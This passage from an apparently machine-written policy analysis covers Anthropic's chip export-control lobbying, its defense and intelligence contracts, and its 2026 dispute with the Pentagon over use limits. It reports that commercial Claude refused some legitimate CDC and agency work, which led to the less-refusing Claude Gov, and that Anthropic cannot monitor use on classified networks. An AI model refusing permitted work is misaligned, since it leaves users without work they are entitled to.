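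The ban resembles the government's rule for chips, since both depend on who owns the customer. But Anthropic chose the ban, so it is a good example of a lab deciding for itself who gets its models (premise 2).

Amodei's language became harsher when the government opened the way for H200 sales. In January 2026 he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. By July, other companies were accusing Anthropic of lobbying for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* that Amodei denied this. He said he objected to selling chips to China.

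### The rules in December 2026

One of the two sets of rules that matter most covers chips that go to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify that American customers won't face delays and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

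The other rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, if they know the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of TPP, counted across linked data centers. That is only about 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

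The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are also exempt.

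In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25, then told investors in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

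### How much time a chip advantage buys

Denying chips helps the safety argument for a lab's lead only if it gives the leader time to be careful. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, and the follower's effective computing power grows g-fold a year. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as well as more chips, so a lab that learns to train the same model with half the computation has doubled its effective computing power. After t years the follower has g^t times what it started with, and it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

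t = ln R / ln g

As an illustration, if the leader's advantage R is 10 and g is 4, the follower lags by 2.30 / 1.39, or about 1.7 years. If smuggling, renting and licensed sales reduce the advantage to 3, the lag falls to about 0.8 years. Doubling the advantage from 10 to 20 adds only half a year.

Fast growth also shortens the lag. If g is 10, a tenfold advantage amounts to a one-year lag. A leader that wants to use its lead for safety testing therefore has less time to do so as the field speeds up, even if its advantage in chips stays the same.

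Amodei's figures for DeepSeek fit the formula surprisingly well. He guessed that the major American companies had two to three times more chips than DeepSeek had, which implies a lag of six to ten months if g = 4. He estimated the actual lag at seven to ten months. This is a weak test because all the numbers come from him.

The formula leaves out several ways a follower could shrink the gap. A follower can copy the leader's models through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China's commerce ministry has rejected American accusations of large-scale distillation. A follower can also find efficiency gains that the leader lacks, or get more chips from domestic factories,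 which would reduce R year by year. Conversely, a leader whose AI speeds up its research could widen the gap faster than its chip count suggests.

### Whether the controls widened the gap

The clearest effect of the controls is on China's supply of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Amodei thought powerful AI would need millions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

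The gap between models is smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In 2025 Epoch found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. If g is 4, the formula converts that fivefold advantage into a lag of 14 months. So Chinese labs were about half as far behind as would be expected from their chips alone.

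Copying and clever engineering could explain the difference, and so could rented chips, because Epoch counts a cluster in the country where it is located, regardless of who uses it. The November 2026 rule could widen the gap if renting explains much of the difference, but it will help less if copying does.

These figures don't show what would have happened without the controls. American companies had far more money to spend and would probably have had more chips anyway. The evidence indicates that the controls made chips scarcer in China and may have kept Chinese labs from catching up, but there is little sign that they widened the gap between models. Kimi K3 suggests that the gap was still narrow in mid-2026.

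Licensed sales could reduce the chip shortage quickly. Amodei valued DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned in a single quarter would equal sales of 120,000 chips, more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock. H200s probably cost more, so the actual number of chips sold is likely lower.

### The case for selling chips

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Every sale Nvidia loses gives Huawei revenue for research and a customer who reports faults in its chips. Huang also wanted the world's developers to keep writing software for American chips. If Chinese developers switch to Huawei, their popular open-weight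 models might eventually run best on Huawei's hardware, and other countries would have a reason to buy it.

Some administration officials agreed. When the government allowed H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers became "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips at home. BIS defended the H200 policy as good for American leadership in AI. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

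There is evidence for Huang's worry about domestic chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market by August 2026. But China was also holding back purchases. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licences in July, but deliveries were negligible and faced scrutiny in both Beijing and Washington. Lutnick's plan works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent on American chips, and it had little reason to do so.

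Amodei conceded to the CFR audience that the controls might stimulate China's chip industry, but he put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and thought it might need ten or twenty years to catch up. He expected the decisive period in AI to come before then. His disagreement with Huang depends mainly on when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives in the next few years, a chip shortage in China now is worth a stronger Huawei in 2035. If it takes decades, the controls may sacrifice a large market and create a competitor in exchange for a temporary lead.

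Other critics object to the goal. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the DeepSeek essay as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese. Amodei partly addressed this in a footnote, writing that China should share in the scientific and medical benefits and that he only wanted to prevent military dominance. That distinction is hard to enforce with chips, because the same chips can run models for drug discovery or for planning cyberattacks.

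### Whose interest the controls serve

Anthropic also benefits from weaker Chinese competition. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and asked for further restrictions. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, attributed his position to competition. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of trying to consolidate control over the technology.

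Anthropic has a conflict of interest over export controls, though the state media that point it out have their own reasons to discredit the controls. A customer who can download Kimi K3 has less need to pay for Claude. Anthropic also competes for chips, and every H200 that goes to China is one that an American company can't buy.

The best reply is that Anthropic has taken the same position when it was expensive. When it banned Chinese-owned customers, it gave up revenue immediately, and those customers could switch to American competitors. Amodei made his remark about North Korea two months after Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic with chips, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Anthropic could afford these costs, though. Its annual revenue was already running at more than $5 billion in August 2025, so the ban cost it a few percent of revenue. A reader can reasonably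 believe that Amodei means what he says about China and still check his factual claims as carefully as Nvidia's.

### A power over the lab's own products

In lobbying for chip export controls, Anthropic was asking the state to use a power that also covers AI models. The Diffusion Rule covered both chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. Amodei called himself a big supporter of the rule, although it could have required Anthropic to get a licence before storing the weights of its largest future models in many foreign countries.

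The government never enforced that part of the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed it. But in June the Commerce Department had already used export controls to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, so the government evidently didn't need the Diffusion Rule to do this.

Congress passed the law behind this power in 2018, three years before Anthropic existed, and the first broad controls on AI chips came before Claude was on sale. Anthropic's lobbying probably made little difference to what officials could legally do. But it made their use of the power harder for Anthropic to oppose in principle, because it had spent years arguing that national security should override companies' wish to sell advanced AI technology abroad. Anthropic could still object that a particular order was too broad or rested on weak evidence.

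The chip rules also depend heavily on the officials in charge. The government restricted the H20 and allowed it again within three months. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and BIS put it into effect without first asking for public comment. A lab can't count on such a power being used only against its competitors. In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

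## Defense and intelligence contracts, 2024 to 2025

While Anthropic lobbied for export controls, it was becoming a supplier to the American military and intelligence agencies. It began seeking the necessary partners and security approvals in 2023. By early 2026, Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

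### Three companies change their rules

Google was the first of the large AI companies to promise to stay out of weapons work, and it did so because its staff protested. In 2018 it had a contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees objected and some resigned, according to Quartz. Google didn't renew the contract, and it published a list of things it would not build. Data Center Dynamics reports that the list included technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

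Google dropped both promises on February 4, 2025. Two executives announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, citing a global competition for AI leadership and writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said Google would still respect widely accepted principles of international law and weigh each project's benefits against its risks. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language was vague enough to allow work on weapons and surveillance.

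Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the ban on military work but kept a ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI wanted clearer rules and room for some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025, DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI had won a $200 million Pentagon agreement covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

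Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions for selected agencies. It announced the first exceptions in June 2024, when it put two of its smaller models on Amazon's cloud marketplace for the intelligence agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to find human traffickers or covert influence campaigns. The bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons stayed in place. At first the exceptions applied only to models that Anthropic placed on the second level of its safety scale and considered less dangerous.

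### How Anthropic became a supplier

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Officials could use it inside Palantir's software to process large amounts of data, spot trends and review documents (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models*, 2024). The partnership saved Anthropic years of work because Palantir already had the customers, and the government had already approved Palantir's systems on Amazon's cloud for secret data.

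Anthropic also worked with the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. In 2024 it became the first frontier lab to help the department evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff for research that included nuclear deterrence. The arrangement is much looser than AT&T's at Sandia, because Anthropic doesn't manage the laboratory and only supplies it with software.

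The Pentagon signed its first direct agreement with Anthropic the same month. The two-year agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic said the work would include prototypes trained further on Pentagon data and forecasts of how adversaries might use AI. The Pentagon's AI office announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. In the same announcement (CDAO, 2025), the office said it was also making commercial models available through several military platforms. One of them was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google's staff had protested.

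In August, Anthropic agreed with the government's purchasing agency to offer Claude to all three branches. It also set up an advisory council on national security. A Reuters report carried by New India Abroad said the council included former senators and was meant to deepen the company's ties with Washington and allied governments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the 11-member group as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market.

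### Who runs the model and who can see its use

Anthropic can monitor ordinary customers' use of Claude and block harmful requests, but it can't do this on a classified network. There, it supplies a copy of the model, which the customer uses through a partner's platform, such as Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models works, mostly from evidence the government did not dispute. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before it goes into use. The model is then static, meaning it doesn't learn from its users or change by itself. Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

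The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, automatic safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy forbids certain applications. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited form of the automatic safeguards. They record a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

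The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Palantir and the other platform partners agreed to it too, so Anthropic also has to rely on them. Anthropic would probably learn of a violation on a classified network only if an official or contractor told the company or the story leaked.

This weakens premise 3, that the lab sets limits on use. Anthropic did set limits, and its refusal to drop two of them led to the break with the Pentagon in 2026. But when a lab can't monitor a limit, it has to rely on the customer's honesty and the customer's own lawyers and inspectors. Such a limit still has some value, since officials who want to break it have to breach a contract and hope nobody reports them, but it is a much weaker safeguard than the technical ones Anthropic uses for its other customers.

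### Models that refuse less

Agencies wanted different models because the commercial version of Claude sometimes refused legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Military and intelligence agencies would run into such refusals more often because their normal work involves secrets, weapons and hacking.

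Anthropic built Claude Gov for U.S. national security customers. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025, and Anthropic introduced it publicly in June. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at reading intelligence documents and cybersecurity data, and at languages that matter to the agencies. According to the company's later complaint, they are also less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

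The agencies' feedback shaped these changes, which matters for premise 4, that the lab decides what values its models are trained on. Anthropic still did the training and chose what to change, and there is no sign that officials dictated Claude's principles. But as a valued customer, the state got a less restricted version of Claude without having to order the changes.

Anthropic relaxed the written rules as well. Its *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers where it judges this appropriate. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis Anthropic had permitted in 2024. The 2024 exceptions had kept the ban on malicious cyber operations. This is a large change in a year and a half, even though an agency wouldn't describe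 its own hacking as malicious.

Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to remove all its restrictions, the company agreed to drop most of them but not these two.

### The contract and the company's revenue

The Pentagon agreement brought in too small a share of Anthropic's income to make the company dependent on it. Its ceiling of $200 million over two years limits the Pentagon's spending to an average of $100 million a year. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If second-half revenue equaled first-half revenue in each year, the agreement would be worth at most about 4% of annual revenue in 2025 and 0.3% in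 2026.

When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its executives gave broader estimates of what the company could lose, which The Standard lists in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. The table compares these estimates with the $32.6 billion. Revenue was still growing, so the true shares of revenue are probably a little lower.

| What Anthropic could lose | Amount per year | Share of revenue |
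|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.3% |
| All existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million | 0.5% |
| All public-sector sales expected in 2026 | over $500 million | 1.5% |
| Sales to all customers, if many were scared off | "multiple billions" | 6% at $2 billion |

Anthropic has also turned down larger sums. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's ban on Chinese-owned customers cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. After the break with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to keep supplying the military "at nominal cost" until the military found a replacement.

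Future sales were a stronger incentive, since Anthropic expected its public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars within five years. But a company growing fourteenfold in a year could do without that money, so the direct payments explain very little of the government's power over it.

### Contractors, clearances and reputation

The government's real leverage over Anthropic comes from defense contractors, shown in the last row of the table. They build Claude into products they sell to the government, and many also use it for their own work. If officials tell them to avoid Anthropic, the company loses customers unrelated to its own Pentagon agreement. Its finance chief estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

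A March commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that this network was the real threat to Anthropic, since it includes Amazon, Google and the big consulting firms. If every company selling to the government had to prove it didn't use Claude, the commentary argued, Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States. Anthropic's revenue figures show that it has since fared better than that, but they aren't a fair test of the threat because a court suspended the government's measures within a month.

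Staying out of defense work would not have protected Anthropic from this kind of pressure, because any company that sells AI to large American businesses will have defense contractors among its customers. But the Pentagon agreement added a reason for a dispute. Officials had little reason to care about Anthropic's use limits until they wanted to use Claude themselves.

Anthropic's reputation with private customers also depended partly on the government. In the March filings, its commercial chief said that more than 100 business customers had asked about the risks of associating with the company. One financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute, and talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble. These losses are specific enough to take seriously, though Anthropic had a strong incentive to emphasize them in a lawsuit.

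The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Losing the clearance would end Anthropic's classified work, which is a small part of its sales. This could hurt safety research more than the business, because a lab can't easily find out whether a model can reveal dangerous secrets without help from people who are allowed to know them.

Anthropic's access to officials gave it influence but not much protection. Besides the advisory council, it has hired people with government experience. Joel Meyer, who leads its work with federal civilian agencies, previously worked at the Department of Homeland Security and on the White House National Security Council, according to his biography at CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Such people can explain the company's views to former colleagues, but they couldn't prevent the Pentagon from blacklisting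 it six months after the council began.

The government depended on Anthropic too, at least for a while, because the Pentagon couldn't immediately replace Claude when it was the only frontier model on classified systems. But in June 2026, less than four months after the break, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". A lab's leverage as sole supplier seems to last only until the customer brings in its competitors, and the Pentagon had already signed agreements with three of them by the end of July 2025.

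### Reasons and objections

Anthropic publicly justifies the work mainly as a defense of democracies, which is also the basis of the entente strategy. In 2024 it gave a gentler example, in which intelligence analysts use Claude to get early warning of military activity, leaving more time for diplomacy. Google used similar language about democracies when it dropped its promises. This argument gives a company a reason to work with the military, but it doesn't determine which limits the company should keep. Both companies could appeal to it even though Google removed its ban on weapons and Anthropic kept two restrictions.

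Some critics think the distinction between supporting an army and building weapons is false. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting systems while denying any involvement in weapons. She considers command and control systems part of the weapon. She was criticizing OpenAI's new policy, but her argument also applies to Anthropic, which lists operational planning among the military uses of Claude. A model that helps choose the timing and route of an attack contributes to the attack even if a person fires the missile.

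Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on the risks of such systems, said in 2024 that OpenAI's new rules emphasized legality over safety. She expected the use of language models in war to be imprecise and to harm more civilians, because the models produce false information and reflect biases in their training data.

Khlaaf extended this criticism to all four companies in July 2025. She told DefenseScoop that testing military systems usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed, and that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. She also thought commercial models posed a greater security threat than models built for military use. Claude Gov partly addresses this concern because Anthropic adapted it for these customers, but it is still a version of a commercial model.

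The Pentagon's choice of suppliers supports her doubts about its priorities. It offered xAI the same contract ceiling as Anthropic shortly after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Anthropic argues that its safety testing and strict usage policies make Claude especially suitable for sensitive government work. The Pentagon may have agreed, but it didn't offer Anthropic more money or make a good safety record a condition of the awards.

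Khlaaf blamed the Grok incident on an update xAI staff made to the model's instructions. She argued that it showed companies can push a model towards their own opinions, which gives them "far too much control over our military systems". Anthropic can't update Claude's instructions once the model is running on a classified network, but it could train a bias into Claude that the Pentagon's tests might miss. Less than eight months later, Pentagon officials made a similar argument against Anthropic.

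## The 2026 dispute over military use limits

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own policy forbids. Hegseth gave the order in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", and that he wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

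Anthropic had faced the same demand since the fall of 2025, when it was discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million staff. The dispute was over two limits Anthropic wouldn't drop, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons.

### The negotiations

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon. In early December, Michael asked him whether the ban on autonomous weapons would stop Claude from helping to shoot down hypersonic missiles headed for the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two versions of his answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called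 this "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed had allowed missile defense. Either way, someone would have to decide which cases counted as exceptions, and the Pentagon did not want a company to make that decision.

In January American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Claude was reportedly involved through Palantir. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir what Claude had done in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. The court record appears to describe the same incident, and the government doesn't dispute that Amodei told officials he had no objection.

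The tone of the emails then worsened. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the two limits "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which ruled out a compromise built around missile defense.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding under procurement law that excludes a supplier's products from government systems and from contractors'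 work on them. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to serve national defense.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. The Pentagon had sent new contract language, but he told Michael that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He offered to help the military move to another supplier.

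At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Within a week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems and Veterans Affairs had suspended access.

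The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems and did not mention contractors' other business. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Even then the two sides were still exchanging drafts. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", and a day later he announced there was no active negotiation. Axios reported that ideas for reviving the deal included a donation by Anthropic to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government's measures were legal, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

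### The Pentagon's case

Michael's main argument was that the government, rather than individual technology firms, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This argument is better than the insults that came with it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out Amodei. If the armed forces depend on one company's model, its terms of service become a kind of military policy, and the next company's chief executive might want much worse terms. Amodei himself lists AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI.

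The Pentagon also worried about depending on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) gives Michael's account of when defense leaders realized how indispensable the company was and saw the risk of losing access. A senior official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." An officer in the middle of an operation has no time to work out whether a contract permits a particular use, and may avoid a useful tool because the answer is unclear.

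In a memo of March 2, Michael went further and claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the classified systems. It could decline to supply the next model, which gives it power over a military that wants every new model within 30 days, but every supplier of frontier models has that power.

The argument about elected government shows that the Pentagon may choose a supplier whose terms it likes. Anthropic accepted that from the start. It is much harder to use the argument to justify punishing a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. Michael was also an awkward person to make the case, since his financial disclosures showed that he had held stock in xAI, a competitor that accepted the clause.

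### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can combine millions of them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). Parnell treated mass surveillance as unlawful by definition, but Amodei was describing a lawful purchase followed by lawful analysis. An any-lawful-use clause would permit both steps, so Parnell's assurance doesn't answer Amodei's point.

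Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was temporary and based on reliability. He wrote that weapons that select and attack targets without a human "may prove critical" to national defense, but that current models make too many mistakes. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon how Claude fails, though the Pentagon could fairly say it knows more about weapons. Hegseth had also just told his department to worry less about imperfect alignment.

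"Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard for weapons than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite the main American rule on autonomous weapons without asking Congress. That rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force and does not ban such weapons outright. In June, Trump ordered that it be updated within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A supplier that agrees to any lawful use is therefore partly agreeing to whatever the Pentagon decides later. Hegseth had also fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and said he didn't want lawyers who act as "roadblocks".

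If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it could have accepted the two limits and given up little. It answered that no vendor should set any terms. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, was not persuaded and said that officials should listen when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences.

### Whether the two threats contradict each other

Amodei called Hegseth's threats "inherently contradictory" because Hegseth treated Anthropic as a security risk in one and Claude as essential to national security in the other. Whether the threats contradict each other depends on what kind of risk the Pentagon had in mind.

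Hegseth threatened either to force Anthropic to supply Claude or to move to another supplier. These threats are consistent if the risk was dependence on a supplier that might withhold its product. The more essential Claude is to the Pentagon, the more harm losing it would do, and either step could address that risk.

But the law behind the designation concerns sabotage, the risk that "an adversary" may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a national security system or otherwise subvert it. An official who believed Anthropic posed this risk would hardly compel it to supply more software, or keep Claude running for six months. Nor would he write a memo calling the company hostile and then, two days later, tell its chief executive that a deal was very close. So the contradiction is a serious problem for the legal finding. It does not weaken the complaint about dependence, but the ordinary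 remedy for dependence is a second supplier, and the Pentagon was already arranging several.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The day after Hegseth's threat, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein set out the government's options in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He explains that the best-established power lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. The Pentagon could use it to get Claude first when computing capacity is short, but that wasn't what it wanted.

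The act also lets the president require a firm to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used this broader authority to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have hardly tested these powers. President Biden relied on a different part of the act, which covers gathering information, when he required AI companies to report on their training runs.

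Hegseth could have made two quite different demands under the broader powers.

If the government used the act to demand Claude without the limits, it would say that this is the same product whatever the contract forbids, and that the act lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad wording slightly favored the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the act applies to AI, said neither side had "a slam dunk".

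The Pentagon might also have ordered Anthropic to train Claude to stop refusing certain requests, which looks much more like demanding a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make firms supply things they don't ordinarily make. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been skeptical when agencies claim large powers under vague laws, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts consider training choices a form of expression. In one of the FBI's attempts to make Apple unlock an iPhone, a judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

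So a lab seems to have better legal protection for the values it trains into a model (premise 4) than for the limits in its contracts (premise 3). Those values could also frustrate an order that removed only the contractual limits. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the military winning the contract dispute, then finding that Claude still refuses some requests because the refusals are in its weights. In this scenario, the government forces a retraining, senior alignment researchers quit, the remaining staff slow down, investors and customers leave, and the state ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. No American lab has been through this, and a government that wanted only one modified model might not mind these losses. But a lab does depend on its researchers' willingness to work, because officials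 can't order them to come up with good ideas.

The threat of an order could have been enough to make Anthropic give in, even though the legal power behind it was uncertain. Defying such an order is a crime, so Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply under protest and go straight to court if it received one. Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation, according to Lawfare.

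Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the threat, saying Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) noted that the administration had promised to deregulate AI but was threatening what was probably the most expansive regulation of AI in American history.

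### What the other labs signed

xAI had agreed to classified use by February 24, according to the Pentagon official who spoke to Albergotti. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic, and Google followed in late April. By May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, as Fortune (2026) reported.

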